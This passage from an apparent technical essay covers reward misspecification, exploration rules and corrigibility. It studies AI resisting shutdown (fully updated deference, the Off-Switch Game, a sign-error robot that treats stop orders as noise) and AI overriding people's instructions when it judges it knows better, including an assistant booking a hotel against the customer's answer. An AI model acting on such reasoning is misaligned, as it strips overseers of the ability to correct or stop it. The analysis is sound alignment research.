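Marklund and colleagues show that this can produce the worst possible outcome, even though the agent at least ends up wanting things that people find useful. In their example, an agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state worth 0. From there it can reach an unpleasant state worth −1, which leads to a highly valuable goal and then back to the start. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the chance of getting from the ordinary state to the unpleasant one is 1% per step. The full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and is worth 0.97 per step.

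Suppose the learned reward function is right except that it gives the unpleasant state 5 instead of −1. Under that function, staying in the unpleasant state earns a reward of 5 per step, while going round the cycle earns only 1.03. So the agent stays, and the person gets −1 at every step. An assistant would make a similar mistake if it saw someone going to physiotherapy so that they could play tennis again, took the physiotherapy to be the goal, and kept booking it indefinitely.

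The theorem covers only this example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever people can only rarely reach their goals but the unpleasant steps towards them are easy to repeat. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), describe a real case from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on human comparisons climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

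Van Roy also discusses King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The genie could have asked whether he meant food too, and Van Roy argues that agents should keep learning about rewards whenever their uncertainty creates a large risk. That would only help an agent that knew it was uncertain, because one that has become sure of a false reward function wouldn't think to ask.

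### Leaving room for error

Designers can't give an agent a perfect model of people, but they can build it to allow for mistakes in its model. At least four methods do this, and they differ a good deal in how much exploration they restore.

#### No hypothesis at zero

The simplest approach is to avoid ruling anything out. Suppose the assistant starts by treating every rate of tea-drinking from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 60 teas in 100 mornings, it estimates a rate of 60%, give or take about 5 percentage points. It stops brewing early, but still assigns an 8% chance to brewing being worthwhile. It now calculates that perfect information is worth about 0.005 a morning, nearly 30 times as much as before.

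Even a very small initial probability on the truth can be enough. If the assistant had started with a 0.1% probability on the true rate of 60%, and split the rest between rates of 30% and 80%, after the same 100 mornings it would favour the truth by about 70 to 1. Esponda and Pouzo's instructor would also recover with a slightly richer model that allowed for the possibility that the first performance doesn't carry over to the second. They would learn that it doesn't, and that feedback has no effect.

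These recoveries depend on evidence that arrives without the agent seeking it. If the assistant gives a 0.1% probability to someone loving a dish that it never orders, the probability stays at 0.1%, and the discount factor has to be about 0.999 before a trial is worthwhile. So giving unlikely possibilities some probability lets an agent learn from the evidence it sees, but gives it little reason to seek more. An agent also can't do this for every possibility. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that any model with a fixed number of adjustable quantities, such as a straight demand line with an unknown slope, gives zero probability to most of the ways the world could be.

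#### Probability for "none of these"

Designers could also reserve some probability for every hypothesis on the list being wrong. But "none of these" doesn't predict anything, so Bayes' rule can't update its probability, and the agent can't work out what to do about it until someone decides what it would mean in practice.

Suppose all of the assistant's hypotheses imply that a person would hate a certain dish, but its designers reserve a 2% probability that the person would love it. At a discount factor of 0.99, a trial is justified if this probability is above about 1%, so the assistant should try the dish. Trying it once is worth 50.5, compared with 50 for always ordering the usual. At a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold rises to 9.1%, and 2% is no longer enough. Reserving some probability can therefore lead an agent to try options that its model has ruled out, but only if the agent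 is patient.

It can also restore too many. If the assistant gives every unfamiliar dish its own 2% chance of being liked, it learns nothing about the next dish from a disliked one, and at a discount factor of 0.99 it keeps trying new dishes until the person likes one. Even if the 2% is accurate, more than a third of people would sit through 50 bad lunches in a row. If the person hates everything unfamiliar, the 2% is too high and the bad lunches continue indefinitely.

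The assistant could instead give a 4% probability to its model being wrong about unfamiliar food in general, in which case the person would love half of all unfamiliar dishes. The person again has a 2% chance of loving the first dish, but now every bad lunch is evidence that the model was right, so the assistant gives up after two. The person has to put up with far less than in the first version.

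#### Checking the model against the data

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another. The tea drinker's 60 teas in 100 mornings favour a rate of 80% over 30% by 6,200 to 1, but someone with a rate of 80% would have 60 or fewer only about 4 times in a million. An assistant that checked how probable its data were under its leading hypothesis, 80%, would have a strong warning after about 50 typical mornings, when the chance of so few teas at that rate is about 1 in 1,000.

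An agent that is certain the truth is on its list has no reason to make this check, so its designers have to add it. Fudenberg and colleagues consider the objection that their patient seller would notice that its beliefs never settle and would rethink its model. They reply that the seller's theories allow every sequence of profits, so a strict Bayesian needn't reject them. They add that their results can also be read as describing what happens before a less strict agent runs such a test.

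A failed check gives the agent a reason to widen its model, and new hypotheses bring new reasons to explore, though the check doesn't show which experiment to do. A check can use only the data the agent has, so it can't test a belief about a dish that the assistant never orders. It also can't catch the mistake about Alice's vegetables from single-step comparisons alone, because a reward function that treats means as ends predicts those choices perfectly. To find that mistake, the assistant would have to explore a new situation, like the nap that separated the two explanations of the salad.

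#### Several priors at once

An agent can allow for errors in its model of people by considering several priors and judging each action by the one least favourable to it. This often makes the agent explore less.

Suppose the assistant knows only that the probability of someone loving the new dish is between 8% and 72%. With a discount factor of 0.9, an assistant that uses the midpoint, 40%, as its single prior would try the dish. An assistant that assumes the worst would use 8%, which is below the threshold for trying the dish, so it would order the usual.

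Yet the cautious assistant would give up more to be told the answer. If a reliable source could reveal the person's taste before the first lunch, the assistant at 40% would gain 0.3, since it would try the dish anyway and the answer would only spare it a possible bad lunch. The cautious assistant would gain at least 0.4, because at present it plans to miss out on the dish altogether. A trial exposes it to the very uncertainty that it wants to avoid, whereas being told the truth doesn't. (An unreliable source is different, as the friend of unknown reliability showed.)

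People seem to behave in a similar way. Anderson (2012) asked people in a laboratory to value options in six two-armed bandits. They undervalued trying an unknown option, and would pay too much to be told its true average. Both errors fit ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. But in an earlier account of such an experiment, *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, Anderson (2001) reported that people's errors didn't change as ambiguity aversion predicts when the options' averages and variances changed slightly, and suggested that mental shortcuts also contributed.

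*The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors* (Li, 2019) shows that ambiguity about an option weakens the incentive to try it, but ambiguity about the other options strengthens it. If the assistant knew only that the usual dish was worth between 0.3 and 0.7, it would value that dish at 0.3. The threshold for trying the new dish would then fall to about 4%, so even the cautious assistant at 8% would try it.

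A little caution is not always harmful. Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2022), in *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty*, simulated agents that chose 10,000 times among 50 options and judged each option by the low end of a range of plausible success rates. For very patient agents, widening the range slightly appeared to reduce typical regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option. Widening it too far clearly worsened the results because the agents became too reluctant to explore.

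*Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* points out that in standard models with several priors, the agent eventually learns the truth. But the agent needs evidence to learn, and a cautious one that won't try the dish doesn't get any.

An agent can also use several priors without assuming the worst. *Reinforcing RCTs with Multiple Priors while Learning about External Validity* (Finan and Pouzo, 2022) studies a policymaker who takes a separate prior from each earlier experiment or expert and gives more weight to those that fit the new data, so sources that don't apply to the new setting soon lose influence. With data from a charity's fundraising experiment, this method let the policymaker stop the experiment in a third of the time without making significantly more mistakes. But the policymaker still needs a separate rule that keeps the experiment going long enough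 to show which sources are wrong.

### Whose beliefs should decide how much exploration is enough?

Finan and Pouzo imagine a policymaker who wrongly believes that a treatment does harm, and so never uses it and never learns otherwise. Because avoiding the treatment is optimal by the policymaker's own beliefs, Finan and Pouzo judge experiments as an outside observer would, by whether the policymaker learns the true effects, how often the policymaker ends up choosing the wrong treatment, and how well people do on average.

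As we saw with dogmatic priors, an agent's own beliefs are a poor standard for judging it. The truth would be a better standard, but nobody knows it when deciding how to build the agent, so in practice the choice is mostly between the agent's beliefs and its designers'.

Designers often know how frequently similar agents have been wrong, which the agent itself doesn't know. Suppose an assistant is 99.9% sure that someone would hate a dish, but its designers know that earlier assistants with that much confidence were wrong 5% of the time. At a discount factor of 0.99, a trial isn't worthwhile by the assistant's figure. By the designers' figure, it is worth 2 more than ordering the usual forever, or about four good lunches of the usual. It seems clear that the designers' figure should be used. They could try to build it into the assistant's prior, but the assistant may then update back to 99.9%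 within the same false model. It would be safer to correct the assistant's stated confidence each time, like the reading on an instrument known to run high.

But the designers also wrote the model, so they have probably missed whatever it leaves out. If it never occurred to them that people eat vegetables for their health, they won't have recorded overlooking this as an error in earlier assistants. Their 5% is also an average over many people and may be badly wrong for this one. The person being served can supply some of what the designers miss, although an agent with a misspecified model may also misread that person's objections.

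An outside judge also shouldn't simply demand more exploration. Fudenberg and colleagues' patient seller explores forever and does worse than the impatient one, because all of its experiments are designed to decide between two false theories. It needs an experiment, or just a look at its existing accounts, that could show both theories to be wrong. At the middle price, for example, both theories predict an average profit of 0, but the seller would actually make −0.3.

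## Does an agent that becomes sure still have reason to defer to people?

An agent with a wrong model of someone may still do no harm if that person can stop it. An agent defers when it lets a person approve, correct or stop an action instead of acting on its own estimate. Designers could build an agent to obey, but some researchers hope for one that defers because it wants to serve people and isn't sure what they want, so a person's reaction gives it useful information. If that is its only reason to defer, it may have no reason left once it is sure what they want.

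### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this hope as a small game. A robot has a plan that is worth $U$ to a person. The person knows $U$ and the robot doesn't, but the robot tries to maximize the person's payoff. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

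Their main theorem assumes that the person is rational, meaning that they allow the plan exactly when $U$ isn't negative. Deferring then gets the robot every good outcome and none of the bad ones. Compared with the better of its other two options, it gains

$$\Delta=E[\max(U,0)]-\max(E[U],0)=\min\big\{E[\max(U,0)],\;E[\max(-U,0)]\big\}$$

The value of deferring is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the plan being harmful and some to it being beneficial, however confident the robot is, as in the hotel example with truthful answers.

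The gain from deferring to a rational person equals the value of perfect information, because the robot only needs to know whether $U$ is positive. It therefore shrinks just as fast, and is zero if the robot is certain of $U$. Deferring to a rational person is then only as good as acting alone, and deferring to someone who might make a mistake is worse. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add that if communicating takes any effort, acting alone becomes better, so a robot that is certain of $U$ never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. They advise people who want to keep supervising a machine not to penalise it for asking.

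The robot gains from deferring only because the person's decision depends on $U$. If the robot were instead switched off at random, with probability $p$ of continuing, deferring would be worth $p\,E[U]$, which is never more than the larger of $E[U]$ and 0.

A robot can also know someone's preferences exactly and still have a reason to defer, because the person may know a fact that the robot doesn't. For example, the robot may be certain how much someone enjoys satay but not know that they took medicine this morning that doesn't mix with it. The robot is then uncertain what the satay is worth to them today, so the theorem still applies.

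### When people's answers are unreliable

Rob, the assistant in the hotel example, considers every value between −10 and 90 equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking Alice is worth 40.5 if she answers truthfully. Neth supposes instead that her answer has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being the opposite of what she really prefers. Rob may mishear her, or she may be lying or fooling herself. Letting her decide is then worth

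$$(1-\varepsilon)\times 0.9\times 45\;-\;\varepsilon\times 0.1\times 5\;=\;40.5-41\,\varepsilon$$

This is less than 40 if $\varepsilon$ is above about 1.2%, in which case Rob should book without asking. When Rob was less confident, and considered values between −40 and 60, the same calculation gave $18-26\,\varepsilon$ for letting Alice decide, compared with 10 for booking at once. In that case, Rob should let Alice decide unless she gets it wrong more than about 31% of the time.

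In general, let $G$ be the average benefit that the agent expects from cases where the plan is good, and $L$ the average harm from cases where it is bad, both counted over all cases. If the agent would otherwise go ahead, deferring is better only if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{L}{G+L}$$

As the agent becomes sure that the plan is good, $L$ and the error rate the agent can accept both go to zero. For the earlier plan worth 1 on average, the limit is about 7% when the spread is 1, 0.4% when it is 0.5, and 1 in 560,000 when it is 0.25, which is lower than any real person's error rate.

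#### Listening without deferring

Neth's Rob meets all the conditions of Good's theorem, so it never prefers less information. Its refusal to defer doesn't contradict this, because deferring takes away an option as well as providing information. Once Rob has let Alice decide, it can't book the hotel after she says no.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 2%. If Alice says no, Rob still gives a 16% probability to her liking the hotel. A hotel she likes is worth 45 on average and one she dislikes is worth −5, so booking against her answer is worth about 2.8. Rob therefore books the hotel whatever she says. If Rob asks and then makes its own decision, the expected value is 40, the same as not asking, while letting her decide is worth 39.7. An agent can value information about people and still ignore their instructions, including an instruction to switch off.

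#### Which mistakes people make

A fixed error rate is a pessimistic assumption, since it makes Alice as likely to turn down a hotel she would love as one she would barely care about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a version of the earlier choice rule, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. If Alice errs this way, Rob should let her decide even if about one in thirteen of her answers is wrong. That is over six times the error rate Neth's version allows, because most of her mistakes do little harm.

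But this only postpones the problem. Suppose that the robot's belief about $U$ is normal with mean $m$ and spread $s$, and let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person allows a plan worth $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain from deferring is

$$\Delta=s^2\,E[\pi'(U)]-|m|\,\Pr(\text{correction})$$

A correction is any decision that overrides what the robot would have done. The slope $\pi'(U)$ measures how strongly the person's decision responds to what the plan is worth. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random. As $s$ shrinks, the $s^2$ in the first term shrinks the benefit of deferring toward zero, but the person still makes some mistaken corrections. With $m$ = 1 and people as reliable as in the lunch question ($\beta$ = 4), the robot should act alone once $s$ falls below about 0.71, even though it still estimates an 8% chance of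 harm at that point.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of mistakes, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli and colleagues object that the irrational person in this model tries to minimise their own utility, which few people do.

### Should deference end when the agent knows better?

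Some deference clearly should end. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible because, although something might be wrong with the car's driving, a toddler is very unlikely to notice it or respond sensibly.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar case for adults. In its model, a person gives an order at each step, and the robot treats the order as evidence of what the person wants before choosing an action. A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person's own judgement. If the robot's model is correct, acting on its best estimate of what the person wants does at least as well on average, and strictly better unless the person is perfectly rational.

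The robot in this model becomes less obedient as it learns. In the long run, it follows an order only when doing so is the best action. The worse someone is at giving orders, the more they eventually gain from a disobedient robot, although the robot learns more slowly because their orders are noisier evidence of what they want. If someone always orders too much food when hungry, an assistant that has learned this can serve them better by ordering less.

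This argument is strong if the robot really does know better. Obeying people who understand their own interests less well than the robot does makes them worse off, and a robot that has learned what they want shouldn't act as if it hadn't. But a robot with a wrong model of the person would reach the same conclusion, and it can't tell by examining its own reasoning whether its model is right.

### Fully updated deference

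Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that uncertainty about people's goals won't make a capable agent accept being switched off, even before it becomes certain. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

1. The agent is unsure which of several goals is right, but believes that people tend to act on the right one.
2. So people's behaviour is evidence about the right goal, and the agent can learn from it.
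3. Once the agent knows the goal, it can achieve it better than people can.
4. So it expects to do better by learning first and then acting than by letting people switch it off now.
5. When it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer.
6. An agent that foresees this already has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Suppose an assistant is planning someone's holiday and thinks they are equally likely to want the sea, the mountains or a city. A holiday planned by the assistant is worth 1 if it is the right kind and 0.25 if it is not, so a guess is worth 0.5 on average. If the person switches the assistant off and plans the trip themselves, they choose the right place but make a few bad bookings, and the holiday is worth 0.7. An assistant that could only guess now or be switched off would therefore accept being switched off. But if it can first watch the person for a week to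 learn what they want, which reduces the value by 0.1, its holiday is worth 0.9, so it would prefer to stay on.

In The Off-Switch Game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

The belief that gives the agent a reason to defer to people also lets it learn from them. Making the agent believe that it can't learn the right goal from people's behaviour would block the second step, but the first step would fail too, because the agent would have little reason to think that people would achieve that goal if they switched it off. If some uncertainty remains that no evidence could resolve, the agent averages over it and acts as if it had one fixed goal, as we saw with the coriander.

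The third step is an empirical claim, and it is false for a weak agent. If the assistant booked holidays so badly that even the right one was worth only 0.6, it would do better to let the person take over, however much it learned.

The last step doesn't require the agent to know what it will conclude. The holiday assistant can't predict whether it will choose the sea or the mountains, but it can tell that 0.9 is more than 0.7. It still has good reason to listen in the meantime. Yudkowsky also makes the stronger claim that if designers can foresee that an agent will settle on the wrong goal, a sufficiently intelligent agent can also foresee where it will settle. It would then resist changes to how it learns, just as an agent with a fixed goal would resist changes to that goal.

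#### Is the agent wrong to resist?

Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, replies that an agent like the holiday assistant may be right. If what the person wants is on its list, and its estimate of 0.9 is accurate, then switching it off would give the person a worse holiday. If the estimate is inaccurate, the agent has made an ordinary mistake, which more capable agents should make less often. In Yudkowsky's own example, the agent gives zero probability to what people want. Vendrov therefore separates the problem of a wrong prior from the difficulty of building agents that keep their beliefs accurate while competing with agents designed only to get results.

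This diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't make the agent any safer. A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes about facts, but its prior still determines what it counts as evidence about goals. If the person wanted to stay at home and the prior left out that option, a more capable assistant would settle on the wrong trip sooner.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Vendrov's reply, says that uncertainty doesn't by itself make an agent accept correction once it has used all the evidence. Designers still need a learning procedure that would give the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers consider this very difficult, and had hoped that building an agent willing to accept correction would make solving it unnecessary. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that they are right about the difficulty, since preferences can't be distinguished from mistakes by observing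 behaviour alone, however much of it there is, without further assumptions. Christiano allows that someone could be more optimistic if they thought the agent was far from having used all the evidence. An agent that remains usefully uncertain for decades could do a lot of good before this problem arose.

### When a wrong model makes an agent disobey

An agent with a misspecified model can stop deferring to people long before it has seen all the evidence. Suppose an assistant assumes that a person's enjoyment of curry rises or falls steadily with the amount of chilli. The best amount must then be either none or the maximum. Whenever the person orders medium, the assistant concludes that they made a mistake and serves something else.

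Milli and colleagues show that a robot acting on its estimate of what a person wants follows an order only if that order would be best under at least one reward function in its model. They find that leaving something the person cares about out of the model makes the robot less obedient than it should be, while adding irrelevant features makes it more obedient. Designers who want an agent to err towards obedience should therefore give it a richer model than it seems to need.

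They also recommend a robot that ignores its prior and picks the reward function under which the person's orders were most likely. This robot follows the first order if that order is best under any reward function it considers. It also behaves the same if its designers misjudge how reliably the person chooses, unlike the robot that is optimal under a correct model. Since it should almost always obey the first order, refusing that order suggests that its model is missing something, and it can go back to obeying.

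#### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm a small programming mistake could do. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for assistance games.) A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. Nine robots in ten have the correct values. The tenth has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

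The faulty robot always takes the risky action, because even the worst case it considers is worth more than 1. Half the time this loses 50, so robots of this kind lose at least 1.05 on average, even with perfect orders. An off switch doesn't help, because the robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from stopping, and no possibility it considers would make stopping the best choice. It knows that people occasionally give random orders, so it concludes that an order to stop must be one of them.

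The theorems about deference don't cover this robot because they assume its posterior is correct. Carey argues that an off switch is mainly useful when everything else has failed, so it should work even if the rest of the system is wrong. If designers instead force the robot to stop when told to, the person can order the safe action and then switch off any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route where nobody can give it the order, it will take that route.

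Carey also considers rewarding the robot for stopping. If the reward is large, every robot stops, including the nine that work. If it exactly matches what the robot would have received by carrying on, the robot has no strong reason to avoid the switch. But even a tiny benefit from bypassing it, such as reusing the switch's parts, would change the robot's choice.

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown orders absolute priority, so that no amount of success at a task could make up for ignoring one. An agent with that ranking would have a reason to stop even if it were sure what people wanted. But its designers would still have to define what counts as ignoring an order, because the robot that took the other route never ignored one.

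#### No room for doubt

An agent may also act as if it were certain because it can't represent doubt. Many machine learning systems make a single best guess of how much someone wants each option, with no measure of how far off the guess might be. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if people make mistakes, an agent must represent its uncertainty explicitly to have any reason to defer.

In 1,000 simulations, a robot received 30 noisy comparisons from a person and then chose whether to act, do nothing or defer. A robot with only a best guess about the person's preferences never deferred. Robots that kept even a rough estimate of their uncertainty sometimes did, and the estimation method that needed the least computation led to much the same decisions as the most accurate one.

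A robot may also have less reason to defer if it makes people choose between options they can't compare, perhaps because one is kinder and the other is cheaper. They may answer differently each time, and the robot then concludes that they make mistakes. Letting people say that they can't choose would avoid this.

### Adding uncertainty from outside

Designers might try to preserve deference by making an agent less sure than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of their game where the robot receives a noisy signal of what the person wants. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait, but beyond the correct amount it also made the robot less useful, and usefulness fell faster when the robot had more options. They conclude that underconfidence will make an agent ineffective, although overconfidence will make it hard to correct.

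This changes if the agent is overconfident and its designers know by how much. Suppose that 5% of Alice's answers are wrong. By Rob's estimates, letting her decide is about 1.6 worse than booking at once. But suppose one in ten assistants with Rob's beliefs has its customer's preferences backwards, so that the hotel is really worth somewhere between −90 and 10. Averaged over all ten, letting the customer decide is about 2.5 better than booking at once. Designers should want Rob to defer if more than about 4% of such assistants have the preferences backwards.

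### Correcting a confident agent in one step

In the cases so far, a confident agent has given little weight to what people do. Whether it has to do so depends on how it interprets their actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. Two blocks are already stacked. One possible goal needs two more blocks at the sides, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Only the person knows which goal is right, and the person and the robot will each add one more block.

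Suppose the person wants both blocks at the sides, but the robot gives that goal a probability of only 0.2. The person places a block at the side. A standard robot assumes that people act as if they were working alone. Someone who wanted the other shape would be equally happy to start at the side or on top, so they would start at the side half the time. The robot's probability for the right goal rises to

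$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times 0.5}=\frac{1}{3}$$

So the robot puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. If the person had started on top instead, the robot would have put its block at the side and built the same wrong shape. Whenever the robot starts with more than 2/3 probability on the wrong goal, nothing the person does at this step can stop it from building the wrong shape, even if we assume the person is more rational.

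Now suppose the robot assumes that people choose their actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted one block on top would do better to place that block themselves, because this would leave the standard robot in no doubt, while placing a block at the side would leave some chance of it misunderstanding. So the robot now infers from a block at the side that the person wants both blocks at the sides. If the person is perfectly rational, this makes the robot sure of the right goal, even if it initially gave that goal a probability of only 1%.

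Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in one step if each goal has its own best signal and the person loses nothing by sending it. The goal must also be on the robot's list. Sometimes the person only very slightly prefers the clearer signal, and the robot can then rely on that preference only if the person is rational enough to act on very small differences. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that even an inaccurate assumption about people makes the robot more responsive and so gives people more control. That is true for someone who knows how the robot will read their actions, but someone who wanted a block on top and put theirs at the side without thinking about the robot would make it certain of the wrong goal.

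## Which methods keep a learner exploring, and when is that unnecessary?

A person can sometimes correct an agent that has settled on a false belief about them, but only if they notice the mistake and the agent accepts the correction. Designers can also build the agent so that it never entirely stops testing its beliefs. Several well-known rules do this, and they usually make the agent explore more than a Bayes-optimal agent would. Some of that exploration is wasteful by the agent's own calculation, so people who defend these rules judge them instead by regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option.

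Suppose an assistant orders a person's lunch each day and can tell afterward whether they enjoyed it. The person enjoys one dish on 60% of days and another on 50%, at random, so each order of the worse dish loses 0.1 enjoyed lunches on average. If the assistant gets stuck on that dish, its regret, the total of these losses, grows in proportion to the number of lunches. Under a good rule for choosing dishes, regret grows more slowly, so the average loss per lunch goes to zero.

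### Random trials

Under the simplest rule, the assistant picks a dish at random with probability $\varepsilon$ before each lunch, and otherwise orders the dish with the better average so far. If $\varepsilon$ is fixed, the assistant keeps exploring at the same rate however confident it becomes. At 10%, half of the random picks land on the worse dish, so the person still gets it at 5% of lunches even after the assistant has known for decades which dish is better.

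The assistant could instead lower the rate over time. If $\varepsilon$ is $1/t$ at lunch number $t$, the first 10,000 lunches include about ten random picks, or five of each dish. The random picks never stop, because the sum of $1/t$ grows without limit, but their share of all lunches shrinks toward zero. But five lunches of each dish are too few to reliably distinguish 60% from 50%, so the assistant may spend years on the worse dish.

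Random trials can fail more badly when the world changes. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that exploring at a rate of $1/t$ may miss things an agent can see only at increasingly rare moments. Suppose a person would love the new dish only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. If the assistant orders the usual except in its random trials, there is about a 58% chance that it never orders the new dish on any of those days, however long it runs. A rate that declined more slowly would catch this pattern but could miss an even rarer one.

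Random trials also rarely produce a sustained sequence of choices. A person might come to love a dish only after eating it ten days in a row, but an assistant that orders it at random on 5% of days has about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of ordering it every day in any given ten-day period.

### The least exploration that works

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower limit on how much exploration a good rule needs. Their result covers rules whose regret eventually grows more slowly than any power of the number of lunches, whatever the dishes' true averages. Over $n$ lunches, such a rule must try a worse dish at least about $\ln(n)/K$ times on average. Here $K$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure that showed which false hypothesis a misspecified learner would settle on. For dishes that please 50% and 60% of the time, it is

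$$K=0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6}+0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4}\approx 0.0204$$

The assistant has to order the worse dish roughly 450 times in 10,000 lunches and 680 times in a million. It never stops exploring, but the share of lunches it spends exploring falls from 4.5% to 0.07%.

The assistant needs this many trials because the dish that looks worse might be the better one, pleasing the person slightly more than 60% of the time. If so, the chance that $m$ trials would make it look like a 50% dish is roughly $e^{-0.0204m}$. An assistant that gave up on it after those trials would order the wrong dish at nearly all of the $n$ lunches. The expected number of wrong orders is therefore about $n\,e^{-0.0204m}$, which stays small only if $m$ is at least about $\ln(n)/0.0204$.

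The closer the two dishes are, the more trials it takes. In the table, the better dish always pleases 60% of the time.

| How often the worse dish pleases | Trials in 10,000 lunches | Trials in a million lunches | Enjoyable lunches lost in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28 | 41 | 11 |
| 50% | 450 | 680 | 45 |
| 57% | 4,900 | 7,400 | 150 |

The right rate of random trials is hard to choose in advance because it depends on how close the dishes are, which the assistant doesn't know.

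The bound is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as $n$ grows without limit and doesn't give an exact minimum for any particular number of lunches. For 100 lunches, the formula gives 226 trials of the 50% dish, which is impossible. It gives fewer trials than lunches only above about 275 lunches. A person has about 29,000 lunches in eighty years, so the bound is only a rough guide for one person.

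Regret also gives a lunch in twenty years the same weight as tomorrow's. The Bayes-optimal agents that permanently stopped trying a dish explored less than Lai and Robbins require because they discounted the future. Choosing a rule with low regret therefore means giving the person's distant future more weight than those agents did.

### Upper confidence bounds

An agent can explore less wastefully if it concentrates on the options it knows least about. Under an upper confidence bound rule, the assistant scores each dish by its average so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and orders the dish with the highest score:

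$$\text{score}=\text{average}+\sqrt{\eta/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the learner has tried the dish, and $\eta$ sets how optimistic it is. In the standard version, $\eta$ grows with the logarithm of the total number of lunches.

Suppose that after 1,000 lunches the usual dish has pleased the person 540 times out of 900, and the new dish 40 times out of 100. If $\eta$ is the natural logarithm of the number of lunches, or 6.9, the usual dish scores 0.69 and the new dish 0.66, so the assistant orders the usual. As it keeps doing so, the bonus for the usual dish shrinks, while the bonus for the new dish slowly grows because $\eta$ does. After about 550 more lunches the new dish scores higher, and the assistant tries it again. However bad the new dish's record is, its score eventually overtakes the usual dish's, but each wait is longer than the last.

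$\eta$ has to keep growing. If it stayed at 3, the new dish's score would stay at 0.57, and the assistant would never order it again as long as the usual kept pleasing the person 60% of the time. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove that with two options and some initial data on each, any fixed $\eta$ leaves some chance that the learner never chooses the better option. Raising $\eta$ can make this chance exponentially smaller but can't remove it, so regret still grows in proportion to time. When $\eta$ grows with the logarithm of time, regret grows only logarithmically, which matches Lai and Robbins's lower bound up to a constant factor.

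This rule needs a list of options that the agent can try repeatedly. Cohen and colleagues say it has no obvious extension to environments where what happens next may depend on the entire past. A person whose tastes depend on everything they have eaten is one such environment.

### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed a different rule in 1933. Before each choice, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, giving each a chance equal to its posterior probability. It acts as if that hypothesis were true, then updates on the result.

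The assistant described earlier gives a person an 8% chance of loving the new dish, and one trial would show whether they do. If the assistant is Bayes-optimal with a discount factor of 0.9, it never orders the dish. If it uses Thompson sampling, it orders the dish with probability 8% at each lunch until it has tried it once, so there is a 92% chance that it does so within 30 lunches. If it gave the person only a 0.1% chance of loving the dish, the first trial would take 1,000 lunches on average. Trials become rarer as the assistant becomes more certain that the person won't love the dish, but they stop only if the probability reaches zero.

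If 8% of such people would love the dish, as the assistant believes, Thompson sampling averages 4.97, slightly worse than the 5 from never trying it. People who would love the dish get 7.3 on average instead of 5, while everyone else gets 4.8. But if 30% would love the dish, Thompson sampling averages 5.5, while never trying it still gives 5. In this example, then, Thompson sampling loses little if the assistant's prior is right and gains much more if the prior is far too low.

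Thompson sampling can also lead to large losses, because it doesn't account for whether finding the best option is worth the losses during the search. Leike describes a case where it does far worse than the Bayes-optimal agent. Suppose the usual dish is worth 0.95, one of 100 other dishes is worth 1, and the other 99 are worth 0. Under every hypothesis, some unfamiliar dish is the best, so the assistant orders one unfamiliar dish after another until it finds the right one. This takes about 50 bad lunches on average. The new dish is only 0.05 better than the usual, so the person needs more than two and a half years of daily lunches to make up the loss. A Bayes-optimal assistant with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps ordering the usual dish.

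#### Why it succeeds where the Bayes-optimal agent fails

Leike adapts the rule to much more general environments, including ones that change over time. His agent draws a hypothesis and follows the best plan under it for a whole effective horizon before drawing again. It has to follow the plan that long because some discoveries, such as an acquired taste, take many steps in a row.

He proves that this agent is *asymptotically optimal in mean*, which means that in every environment the agent considers possible, the expected gap between the value of what it does and the best achievable value goes to zero. The good enough effect prevents any Bayes-optimal agent from achieving this across all computable environments.

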